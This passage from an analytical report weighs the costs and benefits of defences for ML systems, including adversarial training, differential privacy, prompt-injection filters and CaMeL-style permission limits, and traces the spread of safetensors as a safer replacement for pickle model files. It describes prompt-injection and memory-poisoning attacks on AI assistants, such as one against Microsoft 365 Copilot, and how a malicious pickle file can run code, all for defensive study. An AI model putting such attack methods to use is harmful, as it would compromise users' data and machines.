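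An owner with a budget still cannot protect a model if no working defence exists. The managers of the weather software knew about the flaw and had a team of defenders, but the team could not repair it. If the available defences cost a bank more in lost accuracy than they save, the owner will reasonably turn them down, and the model will stay as exposed as it was without an owner. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies begin with light monitoring, which barely affects a model's accuracy and would let the owner find out whether anything more expensive is necessary.

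For some systems, however, the most useful measure requires authority and very little technology. The assistant team could remove automatic replies from its tool in a day, but only if someone whose pay or promotion does not depend entirely on sales can overrule the sales staff.

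## The view that there is no fix worth adopting

On this view, many teams leave their ML systems exposed because few of the available defences are worth adopting. Knowledge of a weakness spreads into practice when it comes with a remedy, because an engineer who reads about a flaw and its update can install the update that afternoon and tell her colleagues to do the same. When she reads about evasion or membership inference, there is nothing comparable she can do. The defences may not work, or may do more harm than the attack through lost accuracy, expense or lost features, so she drops the subject and has little reason to mention it to anyone. The lack of a remedy would then explain much of the ignorance that interviewers have found, as well as the inaction.

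Research gives her some grounds for caution. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) noted in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that attackers had consistently defeated defences that scored well in published tests when they knew how those defences worked.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the most studied defence against evasion. For each training image x with label y, developers search for the small change d that makes the model f most wrong, then adjust its parameters ω to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, they choose ω to minimise the average of max loss(f(x + d, ω), y), where the maximum covers every change d up to a fixed size. Repeating the search throughout training multiplies the computation required.

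The resulting model is also less accurate on ordinary images. Papers on adversarial training rarely report how much accuracy is lost, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated it for 186 models published between 2018 and 2024. The table's figures for lost accuracy cover only the models that Bunzel could compare with the same network trained normally, while the other two columns average all the models in each test.

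| Test images and permitted change | Accuracy lost on ordinary images (points) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value | 7.9 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 4.0 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds), up to 8 steps | 14.0 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), up to 4 steps | 8.5 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

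Bunzel also reports larger losses that rely on related networks as stand-ins. At least one looks wrong, because the 95.34% baseline given for the best CIFAR-100 model is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is much easier.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training then prevents about 47 mistakes per 100 attacked images and adds 8.5 per 100 ordinary ones. It reduces total mistakes only if attacks make up more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 15% of all inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a mistake on an attacked image would have to do about 1,800 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for the training to be worthwhile. That could be true of a system that screens luggage for weapons, but it is unlikely to be true of one that sorts holiday photos.

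New robust ImageNet models have become more accurate on ordinary images, averaging 60% in 2020 and 77% in 2024, and later ones may do better still. But they are protected only against changes of the kind and size used in training. Real phishers blur and crop logos, which changes an image by far more than four steps of colour. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that no known defence offered guarantees against the attacks that deployed systems were most likely to face.

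### Mathematical guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One type limits how much the model's score can change for a given change in the input. If altering the input by r changes the score by at most K × r, and the score is 0.5 away from the point where the answer flips, no alteration smaller than 0.5/K can flip it. Designers have to build every layer of the network so that K stays small, which restricts what the network can learn. Another type, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Each prediction therefore requires many runs of the model, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

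In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the first type up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, their best model for small changes classified 57.0% of ordinary images correctly, against 82.6% for the median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. It had a proof of correctness for 41.2% of images, which covered changes of total size up to 0.14, on a scale where turning one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum counts as 1. A model built to withstand changes of size 1 classified 41.0% of images correctly and had a proof for 22.4%, up from 14.2% for the earlier model in their comparison.

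Results on CIFAR-10 are much better, at 92.7% accuracy with proofs for 81.7% of images at the smaller size. Certified defences may therefore suit a narrow task with few categories. They offer little to the filter team, because a spammer can rewrite a whole message, and proofs about slightly altered pixels have no obvious equivalent for that.

### Privacy-preserving training

The main defence against membership inference is differential privacy. During training, developers cap how much any one example can influence each update of the parameters and add random noise, so the finished model would probably have been much the same without that example. A number, ε, limits the difference. Ignoring a small allowance for failure, any given outcome of training can be at most e^ε times as likely with the example as without it.

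A smaller ε means more privacy, but the values in common use are less strict than they sound. If an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a patient's record was in the data, ε = 3 limits how far that belief can rise to e³/(1 + e³) ≈ 95%, and ε = 8 limits it to 99.97%. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but the guarantee alone does not prevent an attacker from becoming nearly certain.

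Even these loose settings greatly reduced accuracy in recent tests of small language models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. At ε = 3, the model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 90.1% to 75.3%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 79.5% to 46.2%, where guessing would get about 33%. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 recovered only about two points on each task.

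Google has gone further by training a model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that adding privacy only in the last stage of training leaves the original data exposed and can create a "false sense of security". It acknowledges that private models are still less useful than others, but says the gap should narrow. A company whose training data contains no secrets has no reason to accept that loss, though a hospital might do so to protect its patients.

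### Filters and false alarms

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. It is cheap to install, and vendors quote high detection rates, but those rates can mislead when attacks are rare.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and that 100 of a million messages are attacks. The filter catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. An employee who spent a minute on each alarm would work for 168 hours to find those 95 attacks. If the filter blocked the flagged messages automatically, customers would lose about 105 harmless messages for every attack stopped. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500.

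If attacks make up a share π of messages, and a filter flags a share t of attacks and a share f of harmless messages, the share of alarms that are real is πt/(πt + (1 − π)f). Published tests tend to hide the effect of π. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of software that checks an AI agent's actions for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. When the researchers set that share at 2%, one of their own detectors gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one, although it had scored well on a standard measure that ignores how rare attacks are.

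The 1% in the example may also be optimistic. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless text in an ordinary test, but 31% of harmless text that discussed subjects such as security or instructions to AI systems. They chose that text to be difficult, so the 31% does not predict the rate in daily use. However, business email often contains sentences like "ignore my last message and send the report to Anna instead", so the assistant team would need to test a filter on mail like its customers' before trusting it.

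Vendors can usually reduce missed attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The share of attacks that compromised one web agent fell from 91.5% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. With a second agent, false alarms reached 76.7%.

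Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, found a similar trade-off between products. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack on a programming tutor but blocked 16% of harmless questions and took about 1.5 seconds. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 38% of attacks and blocked 3.6% of harmless questions. Maiorano's own filter missed 46% of attacks, blocked no harmless questions, and took 2.5 milliseconds. The test had only 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, so the filter's true rate of blocking harmless questions could be as high as about 2.7%.

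Teams can make a mediocre filter more useful by running it less often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. The assistant team could run the filter only when its tool is about to send mail or open a file after reading a stranger's message. If there were 10,000 such cases, including all 100 attacks, the same filter would raise 99 false alarms, and 95 of its 194 alarms would be real. A false alarm would also do less harm, since the customer could read the message and approve the action.

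Checks on output can work well when the team knows exactly what must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to make a chatbot reveal three passwords and similar secrets. Defences that relied on the model eventually leaked. A fixed rule that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions leaked nothing in a reported 15,000 attacks, though the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. But the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the same text, so they would also have missed any secret that got past the filter in another form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences, and the paper recommends the company's product. The rule also needs a list of secrets, and the assistant team can't list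 every private sentence in a customer's mailbox.

### Limits on what a model can reach

The remaining kind of defence restricts what the model can do when it obeys an attacker, on the assumption that it sometimes will. The simplest version removes one of the model's permissions. More elaborate versions let the model keep its tools but rely on ordinary software to control when it can use them.

CaMeL is the best known of these. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that break its rules, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

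Xu, Liu and Nakayama (*CapLite*, 2026) compared CaMeL and three similar systems with one of their own, using 15 freely available models and running each system against 13,935 attacks. Token count is a rough measure of running cost.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
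| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The two systems that stopped nearly everything also cut the agent's usefulness by about half. A team that rents a strong model would probably lose less. Thirteen of the 15 models tested were small, and small models often failed to write a program that CaMeL could run, in 68% of attempts in the worst case. Still, a separate comparison, *AutoDojo* (2026), found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls a modest, one-time job.

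CapLite gets its perfect score by requiring the model to commit to every action that changes something, such as a payment or an email, before it reads any outside text. The software then allows only recipients, amounts and addresses that the user stated. It therefore stops a request to "send the agenda to everyone who asked for it" until the user confirms the addresses, which appear only in other people's emails. Xu and colleagues counted each such stop as a failure, though a user at a keyboard could confirm the addresses. They attribute most of the lost usefulness to poor planning by small models.

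The assistant team could adopt such a rule for drafts, where the customer is present. It would have to change or drop its automatic replies, because no customer names the recipient. Even with the rule, hostile text could distort a summary or the body of a message.

### The argument for partial measures

Critics of this view say it sets the wrong standard. People buy locks even though burglaries still happen, and companies limit what each employee's account can open even though passwords still get stolen. Evtimov and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, made this argument after examining ML systems with millions of users. They borrowed the idea of "work factor" from a 1975 paper on computer security. Under this idea, a defense succeeds if it makes an attack take more effort than it is worth, even if the attack remains possible.

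With full access to the systems, they found several ways to make attacks harder. Even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system could stop answering after several suspicious inputs. An outsider who can alter a digital image directly can attack easily, but one who has to fool a camera needs a projector or a carefully made object. In video, such objects fooled the model in only some frames, and this inconsistency could reveal an attack.

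Evtimov and colleagues also advised leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate guards. Other software often depends on a model's exact behaviour, and some teams had to run the old and new versions side by side for a long time before they could switch. A guard is easier to update when a new attack appears. Guards also avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training, but they raise false alarms. Evtimov and colleagues gave no measurements, did not name the product they had studied, and expected such defences to last "only so long".

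The argument looks stronger now than it did in 2020, because with language models the damage from an attack depends so much on what the model is permitted to do. The expected loss is the chance of a successful attack, p, multiplied by the damage, L. A filter reduces p, while a restriction on permissions reduces L. For example, a hypothetical 2% yearly chance of losing a mailbox worth $500,000 is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the tool could open only the past month's mail and the damage fell to $50,000, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, even if the model were just as easy to fool.

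Current guidance mostly takes this side. OWASP, for example, advises limiting what a model can reach, and NIST advises assuming that injection is possible. Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft's security response centre, add that each restriction covers only some injections. For example, a rule that stops untrusted documents from triggering actions may fail if the assistant saves a hostile instruction in its memory, because the instruction can later return as trusted content. In a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein planted an instruction in this way. Preventing this would require a second control, on what the assistant may remember. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that untrusted sources often contain the information the user wants, so blocking their influence completely would defeat the tool's purpose.

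Partial measures are therefore better evidence against the claim that no fix works than against the claim that no fix is worth its drawbacks. Limiting queries or removing an unused permission has almost no drawbacks, and a team that hasn't done so can't blame the state of research. But removing a feature that customers pay for is a real sacrifice. The work also never ends, which makes it harder to schedule and to defend in a budget than installing an update.

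### What the view predicts

If practitioners fail to act because defences are too burdensome, they should have adopted the less burdensome ones much more often. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, far more participants used access control than adversarial training, which fits this explanation. But participants had also heard more about access control, so the result fits equally well with the view that practitioners lack knowledge.

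The interviews by Mink and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the view. One participant expected a bank to refuse any loss of accuracy, but most knew too little about defences to have weighed their benefits against their drawbacks. Supporters can answer that a better remedy would have become famous and reached these people through the libraries they already used. That answer is plausible, but researchers can't test it by surveying people about weaknesses that have no good remedy.

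A weakness with a good remedy could test this view. If the view is right, a fix that is reliable, takes few resources and is easy to install will spread quickly, even among engineers who know little about the attack and without any law requiring it. If such a fix spread slowly, the quality of the remedy could not be the main obstacle, and ignorance or poor incentives would become more likely explanations. The file format safetensors is one such fix, because it removes one danger of sharing models and has few drawbacks. Its spread would support the view most clearly if engineers chose it themselves, because a popular library can also switch its users to a safer option even if they have never heard of the weakness.

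## A test case: the spread of a safer format for sharing models

Few companies train large models from scratch. Their engineers usually download a trained model from a public site, most often Hugging Face, and adapt it or build it into a product. For years most of these models came in a format that lets a file run a program on the computer of anyone who opens it. Hugging Face released a replacement, safetensors, in September 2022. Anyone can see the site's public files and when their owners changed them, so researchers have been able to track the spread of the new format in unusual detail.

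### How a model file can run code

To share a model, a developer saves it as a file that other people's software can use to rebuild it. Python, the main programming language for ML, has a built-in tool for this called pickle, and the popular ML library PyTorch relied on it. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model. These instructions can make Python import and call almost any function, and they run while the file is loading, before the user has given the model any input.

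An attacker has to add very little to such a file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a few instructions added to the front of a harmless model's file delete everything on the machine. A subtler attacker could steal passwords and leave the model working normally.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for a computer to carry out. Its first eight bytes give the length of a header, the header lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The drawback is that the file can't contain the model's architecture, the program that combines those numbers into an answer, so users have to get that elsewhere, usually from a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers.

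### From warnings to a new default

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | A security researcher publishes methods of attack through pickle files |
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors |
| November 2022 | First recorded use of Hugging Face's automatic converter |
| By May 2023 | Hugging Face is flagging suspicious pickle files |
| May 2023 | Outside auditors find no critical flaw in safetensors |
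| Mid-2023 | Transformers starts to install safetensors automatically |
| November 2023 | Transformers starts to save models as safetensors by default |
| Around October 2024 | The security company Protect AI starts scanning models on Hugging Face |
| January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 blocks most pickle instructions by default |
| April 2026 | Safetensors moves to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body |

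Security specialists had known about the danger for more than a decade before safetensors appeared, and PyTorch's documentation acknowledged it. Yet in 2023, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* described it as "not common knowledge in the broader ML community". EleutherAI, a research group, had commissioned the audit with Hugging Face and the image-generation company Stability AI. Auditors from the security firm Trail of Bits found some missing checks, which the developers fixed, but found no way for a file to run code (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*).

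Hugging Face changed its Transformers library in stages so that users could read files in the new safetensors format before everyone began producing them. Version 4.30.0 made safetensors a required part of the library, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.30.0*. A maintainer noted on GitHub that Transformers would then load safetensors files but still save in the old format. Version 4.35 made safetensors the default for saving too, according to the release notes on PyUp.

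Meanwhile, Hugging Face scanned the pickle files already on its site with a tool it says it developed with Microsoft. The scanner could only flag files that looked suspicious. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* explains that Hugging Face usually leaves flagged models online for users to download at their own risk.

PyTorch instead restricted what a pickle file can do. Its loader had long had an optional setting that allows only the functions needed to rebuild plain blocks of numbers and a few other simple types. In PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers announced they would turn this setting on by default, although some older files would no longer load. They had been warning users since version 2.4. The restricted loader is safer than the old one but still has to interpret instructions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a flaw in it that could let a malicious file run code. PyTorch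 fixed the flaw in version 2.10.

### What owners did with older models

Casey and colleagues studied whether owners converted their existing models to safetensors after the format came out. In August 2024 they listed all 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face, each of which holds a model and its history. They kept the 1,032 that were created before September 2022, were changed in 2024, and contained a model file they could examine. They then identified each model file's format at every stage of its history.

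Of 4,889 changes to model files, 418 (9%) added a safetensors version. The 9% figure understates adoption, because the total includes changes from before safetensors existed. The paper's other figures imply that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, had accepted a converted file. The true share for older models is probably lower, because accepting a conversion in 2024 counted as a change and so could bring an otherwise abandoned repository into the sample.

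Owners made very few of these additions by hand. In 95.7% of the 418 cases, they accepted a file from Hugging Face's converter. The converter copies a model's numbers into the new format and sends the result to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Most of the other 18 or so additions date from after November 2023, when Transformers began to save in the new format by default. The earliest adopter, who added the format six days after the release, had helped to write safetensors.

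Nearly a third of the additions, 131, were made on one day, 27 March 2024. The previous month, the security company HiddenLayer had shown that an attacker could hijack the converter, which had to open pickle files to convert them. Casey and colleagues suggest that a repaired version of the tool led to the burst of conversions, but they found no firm evidence for this. One organisation converting its whole collection at once would also explain the burst.

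Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the converter's pull requests, covering 35,094 repositories of any age. Owners had merged 13.9% of them, left 83.5% open, and turned down at most about 2.6%. Anyone can ask the tool to convert someone else's public model, and many owners had probably never requested the change or no longer maintained the model. The merged share rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. It was 93% among requests from Hugging Face's own staff.

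Of the older repositories that accepted a conversion, 98.7% also kept the pickle file. Transformers loads the safe version when both are present, but other software may open the old one. An owner may also update one file and forget the other, so two people who download the same model get different results.

### New models, and old ones that people still use

A changed default should affect new models most, but that sample excluded them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old at the end of June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%).

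Qin and colleagues conclude that pickle remains prevalent, and the remaining files matter because one had 7.2 million downloads a month and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. But the same figure means about nine in ten popular new repositories had no pickle-based model. Some of those repositories use other safe formats, such as GGUF, and the share may differ among less popular models. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says only that "tens of thousands" of models use safetensors, which is too vague to work out their share of the more than two million models on the site.

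Scanning does not make the remaining pickle files safe. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the 9,544 pickle-based models that Qin and colleagues found, and rated 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users who see warnings on about a third of these models may learn to ignore them. In a separate test on 706 harmless models, PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 (25%).

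Risky models also spread into other people's software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database had flagged as of January 2026. They found the names of 3,757 of these (22%) in public code in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories. Developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model.

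One of them, a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications. Developers had trained 24 other models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors. Converting the original would not automatically have converted the models trained from it.

These counts measure possible exposure and are weak evidence about attacks. The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one that Hugging Face built for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a program may name a model without ever loading the risky file.

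To see how developers used the flagged models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files. Some programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only after checking practical conditions, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. The researchers found no check in any of the recurring patterns on where the file came from or whether anyone had altered it.

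Nguyen and colleagues identified 533 places where a program could run code hidden in a model file. In 272 of these, the developer had called a function that offered no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had either switched off an available safeguard or not mentioned it. The researchers count both disabled and unmentioned safeguards as unsafe, but a program that doesn't mention PyTorch's safety setting gets the old behaviour in version 2.5 and the restricted loader in version 2.6. The 261 may therefore include cases that a newer version of the library already protects without any change by the developer.

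### What developers said

Casey and colleagues also read 418 posts, code changes and discussions about safetensors and sorted them into five themes. It is a coincidence that this number matches the number of added files.

| Theme | What developers discussed |
|---|---|
| Safe saving | How safetensors compares with pickle, and whether to turn safe saving off for a model that doesn't support it |
| Improving safetensors | Support for other libraries, compressed files and indexes |
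| Particular models | How to use image generators and other models that come in the format |
| Using the format | How to load, save and convert files, how fast they load, and which file to choose when there are several |
| Errors | Failed installations, missing files, files that won't load or save, and models that behave differently after conversion |

The paper doesn't report how many posts fell under each theme, and the researchers chose the posts from Stack Overflow and GitHub by their similarity to a search phrase. The list therefore shows the range of subjects better than their frequency. Still, many of the questions came from people who had started using safetensors without knowing something as basic as how to load a file.

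Comments on the converter's pull requests show why some people hesitated. Only 27 requests had comments from at least two people, and the commenters' main concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files or worse results. One developer asked what the point of safetensors was, and a Hugging Face employee replied by warning what an attacker could do through a pickle file. Another developer, asked a similar question, said the main benefit was faster loading. EleutherAI reported that loading was about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. People may therefore have adopted safetensors for reasons other than security.

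Because of the errors, Casey and colleagues worried that the format itself might damage models. A faulty conversion seems more likely, because safetensors stores the same numbers but handles parameters shared between parts of a model differently. Either way, an owner who sees worse results has good reason to refuse the new file.

Developers who discuss security do seem to know about the pickle problem. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a classifier to find 312,868 discussions of security on GitHub and Hugging Face, then read a sample of 753. Unsafe loading of files came up 85 times, and the suggested remedies included safetensors. The researchers counted problems and proposed solutions in four areas:

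| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software and infrastructure | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers mentioned about two solutions for every five problems with software, one for every five with models, and one for every 13 with data. This supports the view that a lack of good remedies holds back action on weaknesses specific to ML. However, the researchers defined security broadly, and about a third of the software problems were incompatibilities that caused crashes or instability, often without any attacker.

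Concern about a risk may also have little effect on which model a developer chooses. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. In the survey, 87% rated malicious use of their software as very or extremely important to address. But only five of the 16 interviewees described studying information about a model before using it, and one recommended safetensors. Half relied on companies to prevent failures. The interviewers asked about AI safety in general, which most people took to mean problems such as offensive or false output, so those who didn't mention pickle may still have known about it.

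### What drove the change

Warnings alone did not end the use of pickle, since PyTorch's standard format still depended on it eleven years after the first published attacks. This partly supports the view that engineers do not know enough, because many had never heard the warnings. But most engineers did not have to learn about the danger for the safer format to spread, because a few people at Hugging Face understood it and could change software that many others used.

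Attacks don't explain the timing well either. EleutherAI's announcement described what an attacker could do with a pickle file but did not mention a victim. Hugging Face later said the danger had been "an acceptable risk" in the early days of ML but became unacceptable as more people shared models. PyTorch cited a real attack, by an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, but it had already been warning users of the new default. Hugging Face seems to have acted mainly to prevent attacks that might happen, which is reasonable when a single malicious file could reach millions of users.

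A usable fix was necessary, but it did not lead most owners to act. The converter did the work for them, but they left 83.5% of its requests open. One would expect this if incentives are the problem, because the person who downloads a malicious file suffers most of the harm, while the owner has to check that the conversion worked. Hugging Face had a stronger incentive, since malware would damage trust in the whole site, and it could protect many users with one change to its library.

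The change of default fits the evidence best. Before Transformers began to produce safetensors files automatically, owners rarely added them without the converter. Pickle is now uncommon in popular new repositories, but nearly all the converted older ones still contain it. Among new models, safetensors spread about as quickly as would be expected if owners had only lacked a fix worth adopting, but largely because a library made the choice for its users. Owners were much slower to adopt it when they had to choose for themselves.

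### What the timing cannot show

The converter, the audit and both changes to Transformers all arrived within about 14 months, and Safetensors loaded faster throughout that period. Its use was already growing in 2023, before the default format for saving changed. The studies also cover different models. Casey and colleagues mostly followed old models, whether popular or not, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new models with many downloads. Popular new models may come from more careful developers, who would have used a safe format anyway.

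Researchers could separate these causes by comparing new uploads from Transformers with those from libraries that kept their old default. In an invented example, the share of uploads using safetensors rises around November 2023 from 30% to 80% for Transformers and from 20% to 35% for the other libraries. Influences common to both groups, such as the audit, would account for about 15 points of the rise for Transformers, and the new default for the remaining 35. This assumes that, without the new default, the share would have risen by the same number of points in both groups.

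Even a clear result would apply only partly to other weaknesses, because pickle's danger is close to an ordinary software flaw. Developers can stop a model file from running code without changing the model's answers, whereas defences against evasion and prompt injection have much greater drawbacks. Safetensors does nothing about backdoors, which are in the model's weights and survive the conversion. It also can't protect users who choose to run other code that comes with a model. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where a program explicitly allowed this for a flagged model.

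Defaults could still help with prompt injection, for example by making email assistants ask for approval before sending anything. But unlike a model's format, which most people never notice, these requests would be obvious to customers every time, and a team that wanted automatic replies would have a strong reason to turn them off.

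## Whether law, customers and past attacks make firms act

A team with a commercial reason to switch off an approval step may still keep it if an important customer insists, or if a regulator could fine the company after a leak. A serious attack can have a similar effect. Microsoft changed how it wrote software after a series of worms in the early 2000s, and Kumar and colleagues offer its response as a model for ML.

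### Microsoft after Code Red

When the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, the company had been putting Windows through formal security evaluations for about five years. In *What actually makes products more secure?*, Microsoft concedes that security standards could neither predict nor keep up with the lessons it had to learn.

In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on security, and the company began a two-month halt to new development. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which grew out of this work, adds security checkpoints to a project and specifies what the team must produce for them. Microsoft says in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweigh the costs.

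Code Red was only one of the causes. *Security Engineering in Windows Vista* (Lambert, 2006) listed it with three other worms, Nimda, SQL Slammer and Blaster. The last two spread in 2003, so Microsoft was still under attack while it built the new process. No law required the company to do this, but its engineers had little choice. A Microsoft employee wrote in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* that big changes in a large software company happen only "when the boss says you have to do so".

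Other companies copied the process. By 2020, 122 organisations, including Google, IBM and Netflix, used some form of it, according to Kumar and colleagues. But it did not automatically extend to ML. The organisations they interviewed all knew the SDL but mostly left their ML systems unsecured.

Kumar and colleagues report falls of 45% for Windows Vista and 91% for SQL Server 2005 under the SDL. Microsoft, eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* and the news site Softpedia give other figures for what the SDL achieved.

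| Products | Measure | Before | After | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important vulnerabilities, first year | – | – | 63% | Microsoft |
| Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor | Vulnerabilities, first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% | Microsoft |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Security bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% | eWeek |
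| Windows XP and Vista | Security issues, first six months | 36 | 12 | 67% | Softpedia |

The measured improvement depends heavily on what people count and for how long. For Windows Server 2003, it ranges from 42% to 63%. Bulletin counts are especially rough because one bulletin can cover several flaws.

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the SDL. Datamation described Vista's code as largely a rewrite, so some old bugs may have disappeared with the old code. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look, and they had good reason to look hard at SQL Server 2000, which Slammer had attacked. Other companies' software may also have improved over the same years. Still, the drops in reported flaws are large and appear in several products, so the SDL probably helped.

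### Past attacks on ML

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their ML systems in the previous three years. Standards bodies were working on certification, and governments seemed likely to require secure ML. Other organisations had good reasons to act, but hardly any of those interviewed had done so. Attacks on other companies seem to have had little influence on them.

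An attack on a company's own systems may do more to make it act. Grosse and colleagues found a link between past attacks and safeguards, though the link could have other explanations.

Code Red also put pressure on Microsoft in a way that few attacks on ML could. It did obvious damage to many organisations at once, everyone knew whose software was at fault, and Microsoft could correct the faulty line of code. Microsoft said that EchoLeak harmed no customers, and the owner of a stolen model may never learn of the theft. An attack on ML as public as Code Red might well change how companies treat prompt injection, but it would have less effect on how they treat weaknesses that attackers can exploit unnoticed.

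### Duties under European law

The table shows how the main laws, codes and standards stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duty | Date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make systems accurate, robust and resistant to attack | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
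| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | Has applied since 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | The same companies | Design products securely and deal with flaws | Applies from December 2027 | The same |
| UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI | Nobody (voluntary) | Follow 13 principles | Published in January 2025 | None |
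| European standard EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Meet baseline security requirements for AI | Published in December 2025 | None |
| NIST's guidance on AI risks and its taxonomy of attacks | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Identify and manage risks | Latest taxonomy published in March 2025 | None |

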